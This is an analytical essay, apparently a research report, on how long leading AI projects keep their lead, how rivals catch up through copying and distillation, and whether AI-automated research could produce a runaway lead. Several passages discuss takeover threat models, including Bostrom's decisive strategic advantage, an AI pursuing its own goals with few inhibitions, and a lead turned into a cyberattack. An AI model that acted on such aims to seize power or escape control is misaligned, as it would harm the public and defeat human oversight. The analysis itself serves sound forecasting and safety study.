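Diffusion models generate images and other data by learning to remove random noise. The share of papers about language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to nearly 19% in 2025, so the number of these papers grew much faster than the conferences did. The number of papers on reinforcement learning grew steadily over the same years.

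These are sudden changes in what researchers chose to study. Research on language models grew sharply in 2023, six years after the transformer paper and just after ChatGPT became famous. By then, much of the gain in efficiency had happened. The 3,720 papers of 2025 could even reflect incremental work, since a successful new design gives thousands of researchers something to refine. Each large advance may therefore lead to many small improvements.

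Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict the surges from earlier publication patterns. Their method caught 63% of the surges. Of the topics it flagged, 27% later surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics, so it beat chance, though most of its warnings were false alarms. Christiano expects competitors to see an important new method coming, but publication counts alone would give them only limited help.

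### A steady index

Christiano's view is more about how capability grows over time than about how many inventions are behind it. The best single measure of that growth, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score and has risen steadily. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It reports that the record score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

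Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. None was more than about 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress, above or below the trend line. If any of their developers made a large discovery in that period, it did not move the record far from the trend.

The arrival of reasoning models caused a small jump. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for the others. That equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, or four months at the new one. The faster progress afterward mattered more, because a difference of 8 points a year adds up to 16 points after two years.

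Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the same pattern in three of four measures. Epoch's researchers tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, before the first reasoning model, when growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The data show faster progress since 2024 but can't establish whether one invention caused it.

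The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and could not use outside tools, and the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have been slower, or less regular, in work that is harder to check.

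Progress that looks steady overall can also consist of a few large jumps. Suppose a new architecture makes AI training ten times as efficient in one year, better data does the same in the next, and a large purchase of chips provides ten times as much compute in the third. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, grows tenfold every year. A logarithmic graph of it is a straight line, even though each year's growth came from a single jump.

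When an improvement's benefit grows with scale, a single advance can look like steady progress. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues considered developers who keep using the same modern transformer design and train it with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the developers' algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, they don't improve at all. Almost all of the apparent improvement over LSTMs comes from one idea, the transformer, and the added compute.

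## How long a leading project keeps its lead

A new method puts its discoverer ahead only until rivals have it too. Rivals copied the two clearest large advances in language models, the transformer and reasoning models. Google had published the transformer in full, but OpenAI had kept its method for training reasoning models secret.

### The transformer

Google's researchers posted "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017 and released their code. The paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the system, and a university could afford to repeat the training. Google later patented the design but has shown no public sign of trying to enforce the patent.

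OpenAI, a rival, made the best use of the idea. In June 2018, it released GPT-1, a transformer trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. GPT-2 followed in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Google began using transformers in its search engine in 2019 and had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but it didn't open a chatbot to the public until March 2023. Google had known about the design longer than anyone, so the delay came from its product decisions.

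By 2023, copying the leader had become expensive. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 900,000 times as many as training the larger of Google's original transformers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method.

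GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Models that anyone can download took longer to catch up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4's ability on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* GPT-4 used the transformer architecture, which Google had published almost six years earlier. OpenAI's lead came from compute, data and engineering experience, which rivals could not get from Google's paper.

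### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company published a graph showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer, but it did not explain how to reproduce the training. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, along with the model's parameters and a paper explaining the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, a program checks them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar method the same day.

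DeepSeek put the final training run of R1's base model at about $5.6 million in chip time, and the reasoning training at $294,000. These figures leave out earlier experiments and salaries. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for R1 and a speculative one of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which would mean R1 needed a tenth of o1's compute.

R1 was not yet as good as the model it followed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran both companies' models on the tests that developers cared about at the time and scored each model relative to the best result of the period, set at 100. R1 started 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The catch-up time is therefore one month from the full version of o1 to R1, four months from o1-preview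 to R1, or more than eight months from o1-preview to equal performance.

OpenAI was secretive about o1 and open about GPT-4, but its lead with o1 was shorter. This is probably because a company that already had a good language model could add reasoning for a small fraction of what the model had cost, whereas matching GPT-4 required an enormous new training run.

### How often the lead changes hands

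No other model has led for nearly as long as GPT-4. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

Companies lead for much longer than models do, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI held first place for 194 days, from September 2024 to late March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. By the scores Epoch AI lists, it also led with four successive models from 11 December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026, though Anthropic was close behind throughout.

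| OpenAI's leading model | Score | Anthropic's model that caught up | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026) | 161.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (nearly level) | 47 days |

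The differences in score are smaller than their uncertainty, so the individual lags could easily be wrong by weeks, but the overall pattern is still informative. A company can lead for more than six months while its nearest rival is never more than about 12 weeks behind, and such a lead brings far less power than its duration suggests.

Release dates can also hide a longer private lead. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, ended in mid-February 2026, which would make the delay 114 days. During such a delay, the developer can use a model that rivals haven't seen and so can't copy.

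### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an ability becomes available to nearly everyone once an open-weight model has it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Models that run on ordinary computers lag further behind. A 2025 analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

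For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which no existing model was significantly better. An open model counted as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores, which is a generous test. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months. The record score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress.

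Even six or seven months may underestimate the gap. Open models seem to be trained more heavily for public tests and do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may exaggerate it by running open models through outside services that degrade their performance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included two tests in its evaluation that developers could not have trained on, and put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind.

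Governments have measured the lag most carefully for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long ones.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
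| DeepSeek V4 and leading US models (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, June 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

A lagging project can apparently match the leaders on popular tests while remaining months behind in other areas. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at designing web pages in tests by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' set of tests, though they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. On cyber tasks, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

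Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless argue that catching up keeps getting faster. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the model they treat as the start of useful AI agents. The lag halves less regularly than these figures suggest, because the pattern is based on three cases and depends on which closed models are chosen. Matching GPT-5.2, released within weeks of Opus 4.5, took six months. Cloutier and colleagues also measure the time open models take to reach a fixed target, while closed models keep improving. Measured against the best closed models at the time, the lag has stayed between roughly three and eight months.

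### How laggards catch up

A lagging project can catch up most easily when the leader publishes its methods. Ho reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even when a product's method is unpublished, competitors learn from the product that something is possible, so they know where to focus their effort. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

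People also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting the company that ended GPT-4's long lead. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI and worked on o1. But these moves don't always help the project that is behind. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so talented people often move to the leader.

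Independent discovery is hard to distinguish from copying. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer. Several were therefore working on the problem before OpenAI released o1, and some would probably have solved it without OpenAI's example. When many teams are this close, the one that makes a discovery first may lead by only a few months, even if nothing leaks.

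All these routes take time. Ho points out that even a laggard that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Laggards also have to find out which ideas work. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation lets a company that is behind skip some of this work. In the original method, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next word. A company copying a rival's product usually has only the text, so it sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to write similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output.

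| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest model distilled from R1 kept most of its ability, but smaller ones lost a lot. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The poor cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi are weak support for the accusation, because a company with less compute and less training in that field would get similar results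 without copying anyone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* nevertheless treats them as support.

A leader can limit distillation by hiding its models' reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model to itself. Ho guesses that distillation lets a trailing project reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less compute, which would reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage but not eliminate it.

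### Data or computing power

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in 2026 that laggards catch up quickly because data is the main source of progress. Anyone who can use a model can collect data from it, but its answers don't reveal the training tricks and small design changes that produced it. He reasoned that if those tricks mattered most, catching up would be harder than it is. This is consistent with an experiment on small models in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which found a larger gain from newer text than from newer training recipes.

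His argument explains how a laggard could avoid a large expense. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and a rival can get part of the benefit for the price of using their models. But a short lag doesn't prove that data matters most, because architectures also spread quickly when companies publish them, as DeepSeek and Google have done. Some of the most valuable training material is hard to copy from a model's answers. Reinforcement learning requires practice environments, such as simulated software projects with automatic checks, which a laggard has to build before paying for the training.

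Ho doubts that copying can make up for a large shortage of compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such an advantage is more valuable when improvements have larger effects at larger scale. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, ten times the compute makes the transformer's gain over older networks about 2.4 times as large.

If Patel is right, the lag should stay short for as long as laggards can use the leaders' models, even if American data centres grow much faster than Chinese ones. If compute matters more, that faster growth should lengthen the lag. Ho thinks the lag has been fairly steady because the difference in compute has been fairly steady, though he calls this a weak guess. Recent measurements don't settle the question, since Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has lengthened slightly, while UK AISI's estimate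 of the cyber lag is now shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found for earlier models.

### A race between a leader and a follower

Economists have studied how copying affects both the pace of research and who is ahead. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers, models industries with two firms. The more a firm spends on research, the sooner its next advance is likely to come. A firm that falls behind must catch up, through its own research or by imitation, before it can overtake.

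Firms try hardest when they are level, because competition keeps their profits low and one advance would let them escape it. A leader that is already comfortably ahead gains less from another step. In the simplest version of the model, it stops research altogether when it is one step ahead, and waits. If each level firm finds advances at a rate x and the follower catches up at a rate c, the share of time the two are level is

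c/(2x + c).

Suppose two firms each find one advance a year on average when they are level. If the follower takes a year to catch up, the firms are level a third of the time and the frontier advances 0.67 times a year. If catching up takes four months, they are level 60% of the time and the frontier advances 1.2 times a year, so faster copying speeds up progress as well as spreading the gains.

If copying is too quick, though, a discovery earns little, and both firms do less research. Aghion and his co-authors found that a little imitation almost always raises growth, but too much always lowers it. There is no sign yet of too much imitation in AI. Copying takes long enough for a discovery to earn money, and the largest companies are still increasing their spending.

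The model fits AI imperfectly. A newcomer with a new architecture might overtake the leader without first matching its existing system, and several companies are competing rather than two. An AI leader may also have more reason to keep going if its lead helps it find the next advance.

### An illustration with secret advances

The size of advances affects how far ahead a project gets, even when copying always takes the same time. Suppose a project makes m secret advances a year, at random times, and each stays secret for t years. At any moment, it holds m × t secrets on average. If each advance multiplies the project's efficiency by g, the geometric mean of its lead is g^(m × t).

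Suppose each advance stays secret for four months. One project finds two large advances a year, each worth 3x. Another finds 20 small ones a year, each worth 1.116x, so ten small advances equal one large one. Both projects have an average lead of about 2.1x.

| | Two large advances a year | Twenty small advances a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of secrets held | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Average lead | 2.1x | 2.1x |
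| Standard deviation of the lead's natural logarithm | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Chance of having no secret advantage | 51% | about 0.1% |
| Chance of a lead of about 9x or more | 14% | less than 1 in 40,000 |

The number of secrets follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, so its variance equals its average. The standard deviation of the lead is therefore √(m × t) × log(g), which is about 3.2 times as large for the project with large advances. That project has no lead about half the time and occasionally has a very large one, while the other nearly always has a moderate lead.

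Suppose two equally good projects compete and share nothing. One of them is at least 3x ahead of the other about 61% of the time if advances are large, compared with about 1% of the time if they are small. Large advances can therefore create large gaps between equally capable projects through luck alone.

Faster copying shrinks the average lead whether advances are large or small. If secrets lasted one month instead of four, the average lead would fall to 1.2x in both cases. But the project with large advances would still hold at least one secret about 15% of the time, and would then be at least three times as efficient as a rival with none. The example assumes that advances come independently and that their gains multiply fully, whereas real discoveries often come in clusters and their gains often overlap.

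### When a short lead is decisive

The American lead in atomic weapons lasted 49 months, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet bomb was close to a copy of an American one, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the design. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so they overestimated the lead by about four years.

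The US monopoly on atomic bombs did not give it control of the world, or even of Europe. In 1948, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin although their government had no bomb. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make it surrender. The United States had learned to build a bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it needed most of that time to make enough bombs to matter.

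In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether an AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. He argues that this depends largely on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. With a takeoff of intermediate length, either could happen.

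Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting control, by threatening a first strike against any Soviet bomb programme or by bargaining for a strong world government. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom argues that people with a great advantage may not use it because they dislike gambling what they already have, are unsure of their chances, and have to persuade their colleagues. A very capable AI pursuing its own goals might have fewer of these inhibitions.

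His point about inhibitions is a good reason not to assume that a leading AI project would be as restrained as America was. But the Harmon committee's estimate implies that even a ruthless government could not have been confident of winning quickly, because building bombs and aircraft takes years. An AI project can copy software in minutes, so a lead of a few weeks might be enough to turn a discovery into a cyberattack. It would need much longer to produce weapons, chips or robots, unless its AI found a far faster way of making them.

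Some of the leading companies' largest recent jumps have also been in cyberattack ability. UK AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the biggest increases in cyber ability it had seen. The two rivals reached a new level in the same month, as Christiano would expect, so neither had a monopoly.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in early 2026 was about ten weeks. A lead of that length would make its AI 14% more capable if capability doubled every year, but almost five times as capable if capability doubled every month. The same lead that gives a company little power today could become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development.

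## Whether automated research would widen a lead

AI can speed up its own development by doing the work of AI researchers. Yudkowsky expected this feedback to put one project too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much computing power each project has, and how much of the leader's work its rivals can copy.

### When AI does the research

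The idea production function that economists use for whole economies can also describe one project's software. Let S be the software's efficiency, so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. It improves at the rate

dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1 − β).

R is research effort and c sets the scale. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder further gains become as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling S doubles research effort too. Replacing R with S and dividing both sides by S gives

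growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β).

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. Even when AI does all the research, software progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1, and it slows down if r is less than 1.

Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The project starts with one AI, and two papers make its software efficient enough to run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and r is 0.63. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and r is 1.7. In this second case, an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months, so something outside the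 equation has to stop it.

### Two projects on the same path

Suppose two isolated projects have the same chips and make the same discoveries in the same order, but S is 2 for the leader's software and 1 for the laggard's. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that λ − β is 0.2 and r is 1.5, and choose the unit of time so that c is 1. The laggard's growth rate is then 1 and the leader's is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the ratio of the leader's S to the laggard's increases.

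But the laggard does not fall further behind in time. Going from S = 1 to S = 2 takes

(1 − 2^(−0.2))/0.2 = 0.65 time units,

and the laggard passes every later level 0.65 units after the leader did, because both follow the same path. If a unit is a year, the lag stays at about eight months. With λ − β at −0.2, the lag is also constant, at 0.74 units, but the leader grows 13% more slowly than the laggard and the ratio shrinks.

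| Time units from the start | Leader's S ÷ laggard's S, λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 183 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the first case the ratio changes little for two units and then rises steeply, shortly before the equation predicts infinite software. Real software has limits, so the leader would eventually slow down, and the laggard would close the gap by reaching the same limits later. The leader's advantage would be largest in the middle of this process, and how much the lead matters depends on whether the leader could do something irreversible during that time.

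### Copying, chips and private discoveries

Real projects can copy from each other. To hold the ratio at 2 in this example, the laggard has to add about 0.15 to its growth rate by copying. Once its own software is growing ten times as fast, it has to add about 1.5. Ideas spread through people who change jobs and papers that come out every few months, and neither can speed up tenfold, so copying that keeps a laggard close today could become too slow.

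However, a leader that sells access to its best model also sells research effort. Suppose the laggard rents the leader's AI to do its research and pays for as much computing as the leader uses. Its growth rate becomes 2^0.6, or 1.52, which is higher than the leader's, because it has the same AI researchers but easier improvements left to find. A leader that expects strong feedback therefore has a reason to keep its newest model to itself.

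If a laggard had twice as many chips as the leader, the initial effect would be the same as renting, since the chips double research effort. The laggard would catch up after about 1.25 time units and then pull ahead in both ratio and time. In this example, a twofold advantage in chips helps much more than a twofold advantage in software. The leader usually has more chips, however, and in that case the lag in time grows as well.

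A large private advance immediately moves a project further along the path. If the leader alone finds a method that triples its efficiency, its lead jumps from 0.65 to 1.5 time units. If the laggard finds it instead, the laggard takes a lead of 0.34 units. The same tripling saves about 1 unit at S = 1 but only a quarter of a unit at S = 1,000, because software is improving faster by then. An insight into general thinking, of the kind Yudkowsky describes, would raise c only for the project that found it, so the lag would keep growing for as long as the insight stayed secret.

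### How large r might be

Nobody has measured r for AI that does its own research, so researchers estimate it from human work. Forethought reports estimates by Epoch AI that compare growth in the number of researchers in a field with improvement in its software. They range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. The estimate for image recognition, 1.4, rests on the best data, but even its likely range is 0.8 to 2.4.

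Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from that 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, no adjustment | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting bigger | 1.7 |
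| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The two upward steps almost triple r and depend heavily on judgement. Without them, r would be about 0.4, the bottom of the range. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used data on AI laboratories and gave computing power about two thirds of the weight in research. That cut the effective returns by a factor of three, to below 1. Ho says in a later review for Epoch AI that some estimates of r assume software becomes 3x as efficient each year. At his own guess of 10x, r would roughly double. But he thinks the estimates also credit researchers with gains from bigger training runs, and correcting for that would lower r.

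The size of a lead depends less on whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 than on how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. Forethought's middle values imply that a project with software twice as good would improve only about 3.5% faster. For the initial speedup, Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It estimates that software progress would become only 8 times as fast, within a range of 2 to 32, because experiments would still take computing power and many researchers working at once would get in each other's way.

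Suppose the laggard automates its research four months after the leader. Forethought assumes that software efficiency now doubles every three months, so at the current pace a four-month lead makes the leader's software 2.5 times as efficient as the laggard's. If automation made progress 8 times as fast, the leader's software would be about 1,600 times as efficient by the time the laggard automated. If it made progress twice as fast, the leader's software would be about 6 times as efficient. These figures assume that the laggard copies nothing in the meantime. Forethought also points out that weaker AI will probably have made the easy improvements beforehand, which would make the jump smaller. Still, the gap in this example could arise without a single large discovery.

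Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would bring more than three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace within one year, and about a 20% chance that they would bring more than ten years' worth. It has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

An automated researcher with a good idea still has to test it. If tests need a lot of computing power and careful thought can't replace them, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed set of chips would mostly be waiting to run tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

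Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. Computing power per employee rose by even more, so Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means that extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and that feedback can speed up if r is also above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. A useful experiment may need to be close in size to the largest current models, and these have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier even with the same research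 effort, which they find fairly implausible.

The same 27 observations gave opposite answers, so they are a poor basis for choosing either. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used in training. By contrast, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. The exact proportion wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

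Evidence from practice is mixed too. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can replace many large ones. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how far one input can replace the other, though in much of the economy such inputs limit each other.

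Scale-dependent improvements create a separate problem because they need bigger training runs to be useful, however easily researchers find them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r and could plausibly prevent any acceleration. Halving its earlier estimate of 1.2 gives 0.6, but this partly counts the same effect twice, since that estimate already included a cut from 3 to 1.7 for fixed training runs. Replacing that cut with a halving gives about 1.05, which is almost at the threshold.

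Cunningham and colleagues suggest this limit may not be permanent. Developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were building larger and larger models and had little reason to look for others. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would search for different methods, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, or people would have found them already. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automation at about 15%.

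If computing power limits the pace of research, automating research is less likely to produce a runaway lead, but it favours whoever owns the most chips. A small team with a clever automated researcher would lack the computing power to test its ideas.

### Limits on data

AI has learned to do research from an enormous amount of human writing about today's methods, including tutorials, discussions and working code. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists. Forethought's 2026 analysis calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax", under which AI may be as good as people at using the transformer but worse than people at using whatever it invents next. AI could write thousands of its own examples, but models often learn less from these than from human ones.

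Data quality could also become harder to improve. Companies now pay experts to show how they work, and they turn existing software into practice tasks. That method stops working once AI is better than the experts, because nobody can demonstrate work beyond their own ability. AI would then have to create its own demonstrations by thinking for longer or by solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

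Forethought argues that both problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the two-project example, each doubling of S takes 87% as long as the one before. That would still be true if missing data made every doubling take 50% longer. But if the factor by which missing data lengthens a doubling grew by 20% each time, as AI's methods moved further from anything people had written about, each doubling would take about 4% longer than the last, and progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor, such as AI learning to manage with less data, but no measurements. It would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the time the process takes.

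Data could matter more for how the gains are shared afterwards. An AI that excels at AI research still has to learn how to run a factory or prepare a particular firm's accounts. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI could then learn most work in competitive industries within a year, far quicker than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Firms might refuse to hand over the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors, or insist on an AI that only they can use. In either case, the leading AI project would have to share some of the gains with the firms whose data it needed.

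### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Most figures on how much research AI already does come from companies that sell AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave the share of research that Claude "leads". Cunningham and colleagues collected the other figures, including those from a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

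| Measure | Figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own, rated by its own models |
| How much Claude speeds up Anthropic's researchers | about 4x | Anthropic's own, from a staff survey |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8x from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic's own |
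| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic's own |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding by AI | up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own |
| How much AI raises technical workers' productivity | 1.4x to 2x | METR's, from workers' own estimates |

Automating a large share of research can speed it up only modestly. Suppose AI takes over 26% of a project's research and people still need as long as before for the rest. Even if the AI's share takes no time, output rises to at most 1/0.74 times its previous level, an increase of about 35%. Even when Claude "leads", people supervise it, which also takes time.

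OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such a system increases research effort, but people still limit how fast the whole project moves.

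Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether the feedback can sustain itself. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they assumed that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which would mean that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. They estimated that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The feedback would sustain itself if those 4.5 points made AI useful enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

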